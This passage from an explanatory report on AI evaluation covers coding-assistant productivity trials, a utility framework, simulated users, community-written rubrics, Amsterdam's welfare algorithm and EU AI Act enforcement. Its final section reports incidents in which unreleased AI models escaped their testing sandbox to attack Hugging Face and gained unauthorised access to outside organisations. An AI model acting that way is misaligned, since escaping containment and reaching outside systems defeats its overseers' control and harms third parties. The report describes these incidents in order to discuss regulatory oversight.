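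Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and the programmers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects. The programmers reported their own working times, although the researchers checked some against the recordings.

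Those tools are now far out of date. METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning programmers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). They took new recruits an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR believes the real speed-up was probably larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants couldn't give reliable times because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

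A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 60% on the other half, so the average saving is 35% if the tasks are equally long. If the programmer withholds half of the 60% tasks, even a perfectly run trial will measure an average saving of only 27%. METR concluded that its data were very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up.

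Randomising people instead of tasks would stop participants from choosing which tasks to submit. But it would make recruitment harder, because some participants would have to give up AI entirely. METR notes that it would also make an effect harder to detect. An employer can avoid part of the problem by running the trial before staff depend on the tool.

Evaluators who time only the person using the AI can miss extra work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers' gains had persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. Nobody had assigned the tools at random, so something else could explain part of the pattern, and the figures come from a vendor. A company can check for the same effect by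 timing its reviewers as well as its programmers.

### Utility and the choice of baseline

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose a framework for measuring these effects called Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because of using the system:

U = C_after − C_before.

C is a set of measurements of a particular person's capability, such as speed, decision quality and skill without help, for a given goal, setting and time. Keeping the measurements separate matters because a person can get faster while becoming less skilled.

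The result depends on the baseline, and Mondal and Bhardwaj allow two. An evaluator can measure lasting change by comparing people with how they were before they first used the system, or immediate help by comparing their performance with and without it at the same point in time.

Suppose a company gives a junior engineer a coding assistant and tests her again six months later. The figures are invented.

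| Who takes the test, and when | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The engineer before she gets the assistant | 50% |
| The engineer six months later, with the assistant | 80% |
| The engineer six months later, without it | 45% |
| A similar colleague who never had it, six months later | 60% |

The immediate help is 80 − 45, or 35 percentage points, and the lasting change is 45 − 50, or −5 points. Comparing her with her colleague lowers the lasting change to −15 points, because she would probably have improved over six months anyway. It also lowers the immediate benefit to 20 points. The assistant looks more helpful when measured against her own unassisted work, partly because her skill has declined. To measure the assistant's effect, an evaluator therefore needs a comparison group as well as a baseline.

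Only a follow-up test without the AI can produce the 45% figure. In the trial, medical students diagnosed better while they had a language model. To find out whether the students had learned anything, the researchers would have to give them new cases a few weeks later without the model. Mondal and Bhardwaj want companies that sell educational AI to report this kind of result.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the AI is always available and its mistakes do little harm. The loss matters much more when the same people have to check the AI's work or take over when it fails.

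### Three ways a good score can mislead

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which a system did well on its usual measure but disappointed in use, and identified three types of failure.

The term *proxy displacement* means treating something easy to measure as if it were the thing that matters. For example, American health-care software used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients had, on average, 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of automatic enrolments in extra care instead of 17.7%.

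*Temporal collapse* means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. For example, mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of meaningful benefit at longer follow-up.

Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term *distributional concealment* for cases where a good average hides failures among particular groups or in new settings. The Epic sepsis model is an older case that fits this description, although they don't assign it to a type. The model warned hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but they report, citing an outside study from 2021, that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The paper's table of cases is inconsistent with these figures, because it describes the outside result as high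 or reasonable performance.

Those percentages don't show whether the alerts helped. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest checking whether the model found patients whom clinicians weren't already treating with antibiotics. An accurate alert adds little if the patient is already being treated, and a model that misses most cases could still be useful if it catches the ones that staff overlook.

The 28 cases can't show how common these failures are, because Mondal and Bhardwaj selected cases where the score and the result diverged. Several, including the sepsis model and the cost software, also predate today's generative AI. The cases are more useful as a list of things to check before trusting a score.

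### A coding assistant that helps some engineers

To show how the framework would work, Mondal and Bhardwaj invent a company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The vendor reports that DevAssist scores 89% on a coding benchmark and that engineers finish assigned tasks 32% faster with it. On that evidence, the company would deploy it.

Under the framework, the company first lists the people affected and their goals. The people affected include senior and junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the customers who will use the software. The company then chooses constructs and indicators for each group, such as skill acquisition for juniors. Next, it writes down how the assistant might help or harm each group so that it can test those predictions. Finally, it measures utility for each group over time and compares people alone, the AI alone and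 people with the AI.

In the example, utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. Juniors finish work faster at first but may lose the ability to do it unaided. The security score reflects a concern that code can pass its tests and still be unsafe. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a study in which about 40% of the programs written by an early version of GitHub Copilot contained a known type of vulnerability.

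The three scores are invented, so they are not evidence that coding assistants harm juniors. The scale has no natural unit, and combining the scores would require someone to decide how much each group counts. Keeping them separate helps the company see options it could miss with a single score. It could start with senior engineers, have juniors do some work without the assistant, and add security reviewers before the amount of code to review increases.

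### When users' ratings mislead

The programmers in METR's study were wrong about their own speed, but users are often the best source on other matters, such as whether they understood a reply. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations.

Researchers at Google studied chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some participants used a basic chatbot, and others used one that followed a structured plan, with steps such as gathering background and suggesting questions for the doctor. Both chatbots used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 American adults. Three clinicians who did not know the study design rated a sample of 272 conversations.

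Clinicians and users both rated the structured chatbot higher than the basic version. Clinicians rated 67.2% of its conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% for the basic one, and 73.8% of its users felt prepared, compared with 57.0%. But clinicians' and users' ratings of the same conversation were not significantly correlated, so a user's satisfaction did not reliably indicate that a clinician would rate the conversation highly.

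The two kinds of rating may still be related. Clinicians gave over 90% of conversations good marks for safety, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly every score is high. Both groups' ratings would have led to the same choice between the two chatbots, but to find the few bad conversations, a clinic would need clinicians to read a sample that includes conversations with satisfied users.

Clinicians rated only finished conversations, which excluded the 42% of the 866 conversations that ended before the person finished preparing. If people quit because the chatbot kept repeating itself, the ratings will be too high. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the structured chatbot was better than writing a list of questions on paper.

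A sensible rule is to ask users about what they experienced and measure the rest. Users can report whether a reply was clear, whether they felt rushed and why they gave up, but they usually can't tell whether a fluent answer was correct or how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Whether simulated users can replace real ones

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person, such as a worried parent or a programmer with a deadline. It can hold thousands of conversations without getting tired or being harmed.

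Hua and colleagues used simulated patients to fix a weakness in their test. In a scripted conversation, the patient mentions diabetes at a set point whether or not the chatbot asks. Their simulated patient mainly answered the chatbot's questions, so it might never mention diabetes unless the chatbot asked.

Simulation is also useful for testing situations that would be dangerous or difficult to stage with real people. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users for health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. For a Kenyan diabetes coaching service, the researchers combined 10 personas with scenarios in which users mentioned emergency symptoms while asking a routine question about diet, or couldn't afford to follow the advice.

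But simulated users may be too cooperative. In the UK study, people often left out necessary information or ignored a correct suggestion. A language model given a list of symptoms may describe them clearly and accept good advice. It may also keep talking when a real person would close the app.

Mondal and Bhardwaj regard this as the strongest objection to their framework, which relies partly on simulated users to save time. They answer that evaluators must first calibrate the simulation against data from real deployments and should never approve a system on simulated results alone. In the DevAssist example, a simulation takes nine days to predict a 23% drop in junior engineers' unassisted skill. The company could trust that figure only if someone had already followed similar engineers for long enough to see whether such predictions come true, so simulation can reduce the number of long studies,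 but at least one is still needed first.

An evaluator can check a simulation by repeating a completed human study with simulated users. If real patients using a chatbot chose the wrong level of care in 50% of cases and simulated patients did in 10%, the simulation cannot provide a usable estimate of the failure rate. It may still be good at finding faults, because a chatbot that fails even when the user is clear and patient will probably fail with a confused one.

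Automated graders need a similar check. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a test of emergency triage tools in which people and a language model graded conversations on the same scorecard, which lets evaluators compare their grades. The researchers screened the conversations for malfunctions before people graded them. This saves graders' time, but a deployer should count malfunctions as failures, since real patients would encounter them.

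### Cost and time

Developers release new models every few months, so a long trial may finish after its subject is obsolete, as METR's first trial did. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the cost of a study should be weighed against the harm it could prevent, which in their cases includes injured patients and security breaches. That is a good argument for studying a system that could do serious harm, but a weaker one for studying a tool that drafts meeting notes. Because they selected their cases, the cases also can't show how often a study would have prevented the harm.

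A useful trial can also cost less than people expect. Becker and colleagues' figures imply that the programmers worked about 490 hours at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000 in pay. At the same rate, the company considering DevAssist would spend that much on about six minutes of work from each of its 5,000 engineers. The trial would add less than that to the company's costs, because the engineers would be doing work it needed anyway. The company would also have to pay for designing the trial and analysing the results.

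Organisations can also use data they already collect. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, that linked patients' use of a chatbot to the hospital's records. This let the researchers follow clinical outcomes without asking every patient what had happened.

Organisations can also save money by sharing the work of testing. Schwartz and Waters propose a common testing service called FRAME, in which large remote panels would try commercial systems on realistic tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. Sponsors would pay for the tests so that each organisation didn't have to build its own. A clinic could learn from a remote panel how people in general use a chatbot, but it would still have to find out how its own nurses handle the calls that follow.

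The cheapest methods are better for deciding what to study than for measuring an effect. METR (2026) considers surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) also tried estimating time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher treated them as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

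The clinic could reasonably start by having two clinicians grade simulated conversations, including emergencies, to find obvious faults. After fixing these, it could watch 50 patients use the chatbot with a nurse ready to step in. That would reveal common problems, such as confusing questions, but could easily miss rare ones. If a serious failure occurred in none of 50 independent conversations, its rate could still be as high as about 6%. The clinic could then use the chatbot on randomly chosen days and compare missed emergencies, waiting times and calls to the front desk with those on other days.

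## Involving the people a system affects

Many of the people an AI system affects never use it, so tests with users leave them out. The rail operator's screeners see the applications ranked near the top. The applicant in fortieth place could explain the two-year gap in her work history, but nobody at the operator will ask her.

Affected people also know how a mistake can harm them. In Amsterdam, when a welfare application looks suspicious, officials can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing, but an applicant who is cleared may still have had to wait for money she needed. A developer who counted her case only as a false alarm would miss this harm.

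One person's case can't show a pattern. If an algorithm wrongly flags an applicant, she can describe the investigation that follows, but she can't tell whether the algorithm flags women more often than men. Evaluators need accounts like hers to decide what to measure, but they also need data on many applicants to measure it.

| Method | How it works | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
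| Standing representatives | Trained people with relevant experience advise officials or sit on committees | Repeated decisions, including those with confidential evidence | They may drift away from the people they speak for |
| Panels | A group studies a question and makes recommendations | Choices about how much risk is acceptable | A small group can miss rare experiences |
| Workshops | People react to examples and explain what is wrong with them | Finding out what a good output looks like | They usually end before anyone acts on the results |
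| Community-informed rubrics | Evaluators turn what people said into a checklist | Scoring many outputs in the same way | Points on which people disagree may drop out |

Panels vary in how they choose members and what they ask members to do. *Ethics for the Smart City*, from IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes a framework that uses mini-publics and deliberative polling to assess AI in cities. A mini-public is a small group, usually chosen by lot, that resembles the wider population. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of people, let them learn about and discuss the issue, then survey them again to see whether their views have changed.

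### Rubrics that communities helped to write

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tested whether workshops could produce criteria that software can apply. They worked with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Team members from each community helped choose two objects that mattered to it.

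In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs, or listened to descriptions of them. They said whether each image could represent the object to the general public, and why. They then listed the features that mattered most.

The researchers turned the answers into six rubrics, each with a handful of yes-or-no criteria. For example, an image of a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body, had to show a long stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It could not show a curved handle, a wooden walking stick or candy-cane stripes. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

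For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch, required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person can't use. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Four of the five image generators in the study got that membrane wrong in every image, so this rubric would have missed one of their most consistent mistakes. GPT-4o did better on the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, where its criteria largely overlapped with the community's.

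Participants expressed some preferences that even complete factual knowledge would not reveal, so they had to be asked. Notetaking devices have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, but blind participants consistently wanted images to show the braille one, because it emphasises touch and supports their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

Johnson and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply the community-informed rubrics to 50 images of each object and compared its judgments with those of a researcher who had run the workshops. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what the agreement would have been if GPT-4o had failed every image.

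| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if GPT-4o had failed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

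Agreement of 78% to 88% is weak evidence that GPT-4o judged the images well, because most of them were bad, and a judge that rejected everything would have matched or beaten it on five of the six objects. GPT-4o would also have made a poor filter, since it passed about 10 of the 50 notetaker images and the researcher would have accepted only two or three of those.

The results for individual criteria are more useful. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern. Many of the criteria it judged poorly were highly important to the communities. An evaluator could use software to check colours and have a person check shapes and materials. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, but misread images were still the main source of errors in Kelly and colleagues' tests of late-2026 models. Each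 criterion therefore needs its own check against human judgement.

The study provides less evidence about whether the rubrics capture what each community wants. The rubrics matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the workshop images, but the researchers had used those same verdicts to write the rubrics. Participants also disagreed on a third of the images. The researchers left out the most contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, and acknowledge that this risks repeating the dominant view.

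### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Mistakes by AI systems can demean or misrepresent people, as with a wrong picture of a drum, or leave them without money when the mistake is a decision about welfare. Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications should be investigated. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

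Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it reaches its scores, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and any previous benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them.

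#### What the Participation Council objected to

City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and people who advocate for them. Its members distrusted the plan from the start. After two more meetings, the city had reduced the number of variables, dropping some that could introduce bias, including age.

The council still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It argued that using an algorithm on applicants was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure understates what the city hoped to find, because Smart Check also looked for significant errors. But the objection applies even to an unbiased model, which would still have scored about 97 honest applicants for every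 three fraudulent ones, and no bias test can determine whether that is acceptable.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

#### What the city measured

Officials decided that a fair model would spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly between groups. Their measure was

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group.

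A common alternative is

false discovery rate = people wrongly flagged / everyone flagged in the group.

The choice of measure affected which group the model appeared to treat worse. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so it was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure. But 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, so it was harsher on Dutch applicants by the other measure.

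The city corrected the first problem by changing how much weight different past cases had in training. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same false positive share. However, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened this gap, which the city had not set out to fix.

The city next tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. The register entry gives the dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. To pass the pilot, the model had to treat groups without bias and find problem applications better than caseworkers did.

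The model failed both. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed scrutiny. The bias had also reversed, so Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

Part of this failure was probably easy to fix. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the threshold for flagging someone was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. It also says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which prevented a direct comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center account, however, a person also reviewed each application.

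#### Why it stopped, and what participation changed

Staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on Deloitte.

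Participation changed what went into the model, but the council did not stop the project. The project ended because of the pilot's results and because an official expected other politicians to hold him to them. The council was right to fear discrimination, but neither it nor the city could have known which groups would suffer. The city's earlier tests had suggested the opposite bias.

The case also doesn't show that the council should have had a veto. A veto in March 2022 would have saved some of the money and spared applicants the pilot. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check, and its own analysis found that they were biased too, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. The city could have asked the council about that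 before designing Smart Check.

The city might then have built something else. Members wanted it to deal with rising living costs, paperwork and officials' distrust of welfare recipients. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A consultation about which variables to include in a fraud model could not have led to such an algorithm.

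### Patient representatives and the proposal to copy them

Unlike the Participation Council, which advised from outside, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes patients in its review of drugs and medical devices. Its Patient Representative Program grew out of the HIV/AIDS crisis of the late 1980s, when patients demanded a more active role in regulation. According to FDA slides, the first representative served on the Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee in February 1991.

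A representative must have experience of the disease as a patient or main caregiver and know about most of the treatments. Representatives don't need scientific training, and the FDA teaches new ones how regulation works. They sit on advisory committees and consult with the staff who review products. According to an archived FDA page from 2008, they are usually voting members, except on medical device committees, although the committees only advise the agency.

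Most representatives become special government employees, so they must pass a check for conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a company that a decision could affect. They can then see confidential information. An AI evaluator who has to keep test items secret could use the same arrangement to let at least a few affected people examine the test without making it public.

*A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, June 2026) proposed copying the programme for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a housing voucher or bail. A "decision subject" is the person the decision is about. For example, people who had looked for work through automated hiring systems could advise on which risks to test for, which metrics matter and what companies should disclose. Job centres and libraries could help recruit them.

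The memo, by Anna Lenhart, makes three proposals. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, would consult representatives when it buys such systems. NIST would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Congress would write similar programmes into future AI laws.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, so a patient representative has a decision to influence. Most AI systems in the US need no such approval, which makes government purchasing a sensible place to start. Patients with the same disease also tend to want the same treatment to work, whereas job applicants compete with one another. Someone who got work through a hiring tool may see it differently from someone it rejected, so a programme would need representatives from both groups.

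Committee seats can also go to the wrong people or stay empty. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports complaints that many of the FDA's consumer seats, which are separate from its patient seats, were vacant or held by people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that any pilot evaluate the representatives' experience and their effect on final decisions. This evaluation is worthwhile because the FDA's three decades of practice do not by themselves show that its decisions improved.

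### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act stops short of requiring participation. Under Article 27, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

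Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives the current wording. The assessment must describe

- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system;
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

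The organisation must send the results to a supervising authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. Since July 2026 it has been able to reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The article does not require the organisation to speak to anyone in the groups it lists.

Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people. If the rail operator were in the EU, it would therefore have to tell applicants about its ranking tool, but it would not have to ask for their views on it.

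None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the requirements for deployers now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a civil-society organisation that opposed the delay, warns that companies may rush non-compliant systems to market before the requirements start.

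Other laws can require more. The EU's data protection regulation, as adopted in 2016, requires organisations that carry out a data protection assessment to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which leaves them much discretion. Some national labour laws are stronger. In Germany, a works council, which staff elect to represent them, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

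American rules vary by place and use. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but auditors can measure outcomes for different groups without asking the people in those groups what matters to them.

A duty to inform also does little good if the information is out of date. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the system as out of use. But the text, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating, although the pilot had found otherwise two years earlier.

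### Common failures and their remedies

Consulting people without giving them any real influence is known as participation-washing. Amsterdam did better, because it changed the model after the council's comments. But it asked for advice on a project the council wanted to end, and the council eventually stopped taking part. An organiser can reduce this risk by stating at the first meeting which decisions are still open, including whether the project can still be cancelled. If it can't, people can decide whether the meeting is worth their time. The organisation should then answer each objection in writing and, if it changes nothing, explain why.

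Participation can also become unpaid work for people with little time or money. Johnson and colleagues paid each British participant £75 and each Indian participant 500 rupees, then worth about £5. Differences in living costs explain some of that gap, but an organiser should be able to defend its rates to both groups. It should also cover travel, childcare and interpreters, and check whether payment would reduce any welfare benefits participants receive.

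Volunteers are often unrepresentative. The workshops took place in English, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so people in Kerala who speak only Malayalam had no voice. Random selection helps, but a small panel can still miss rare experiences. If a share p of the population has had a particular problem, the chance that a random panel of n people includes at least one of them is

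1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a problem affects 5% of people, a panel of 15 has only a 54% chance of including someone who has had it. Raising that to 95% would take 59 people. Recruiting the people most likely to have had the problem, such as applicants whom officials investigated and cleared, needs fewer participants. A group chosen this way can identify problems but can't show how common they are, so evaluators should measure that separately. When participants disagree, as they did about the red tape, evaluators can score the system under each view and report both results.

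Local findings are also hard to apply elsewhere. A guide cane rubric from the UK might not suit blind people in Tanzania, and a large developer would have to cover thousands of communities. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a language model write the first draft of a rubric and community members check it. If they find little wrong, as might happen with the saree, the developer can move on. If they find basic mistakes, as with the notetaker, the developer should hold full workshops. Some broad questions may also apply elsewhere, since all three communities asked whether the object could do its job and whether anyone could mistake it for something else.

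Paying participants is probably a much smaller obstacle than finding people in each community who can recruit them, run the workshops and understand the answers. The study's 27 participants received roughly £830 in total, so at the same average rate, fees for 1,000 communities would come to less than £300,000, a small sum for a major AI company.

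## The part of regulators and independent evaluators

Affected people can explain how a mistake harms them, but they can't make a developer open its records. A regulator may have the legal power to demand access to those records, and an independent evaluator has the skills to examine them. Standards bodies write evaluation methods that both can use.

These roles are easy to mix up, partly because people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI*. If a vendor tells the clinic that its chatbot is "independently certified", a regulator may have approved it, an outside laboratory may have tested it, or the vendor may have filled in a form based on a published standard.

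| Role | What it does | What it needs from an evaluation | Access it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets and enforces requirements | Evidence about a particular legal duty, strong enough to survive an appeal | Power to demand documents, and sometimes the model, from an unwilling company |
| Independent evaluator | Produces evidence | A precise claim to test, and freedom to report the result | Depends on the claim, from ordinary use of the product to the model's internal workings |
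| Standards body | Defines methods | Results from several laboratories that used the same method, to see whether they agree | Little access to any one product, but plenty of data on how the method performed |

For the clinic, a standards body could define how to count missed emergencies, an evaluator could count them, and a regulator could set the legal limit. Even with a good standard, someone has to check that it was followed, and a favourable test report does not authorise launch.

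One organisation can also hold two roles. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules on AI models and can test the models itself. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems, has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators should work.

The access an evaluator needs depends on what it is testing. OpenAI sorts the claims that outside evaluators test into three types: whether a model can do something, whether its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. An evaluator may need a version with the safeguards switched off to test what the model can do, but it needs the safeguards that customers will get to test whether they hold. Comparing models requires the same conditions for each, which is difficult if each developer sets its own terms.

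### The EU's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. National authorities deal with other AI systems in their own countries, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the clinic were in the EU, the AI Office would oversee the model underneath the chatbot, and a national authority would usually handle questions about the chatbot itself.

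The European Commission lists its powers over the most advanced models. It can

- request information;
- request access to a model in order to evaluate it;
- require the developer to reduce a risk;
- fine the developer;
- request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

It describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and keeps these powers for cases where talking is not enough.

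The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be a much larger share of a small developer's income.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission would evaluate an AI model. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that run it. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, to keep the test confidential.

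The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contract with the developer or one of its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, with reasons. It also has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine.

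Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), argued that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose, but the Commission's list contradicts him. Under the implementing act, the Commission can even block a model temporarily before opening formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent, the potential harm is serious and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. Scannell also argued, more convincingly, that a ban may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet.

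The European Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. It appoints them for renewable 24-month terms and publishes their declarations of interest. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the panel can issue an alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert activates the Commission's investigative powers.

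### Whether testing before release is exempt

The first real test of these powers concerns unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that such models had left their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a similar incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early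 December and could open formal investigations that month.

The companies may have a defence. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is "put into service or placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An attack on Hugging Face's systems affected the real world, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test. Lawmakers presumably had deliberate trials in mind when they excluded real-world testing from the exemption, so it is unclear whether an accidental one counts. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

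Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has made a legal case that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, whether or not the system escapes. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks this does not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the law will need updating if the exemption turns out to be broad, because the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when the public gets it.

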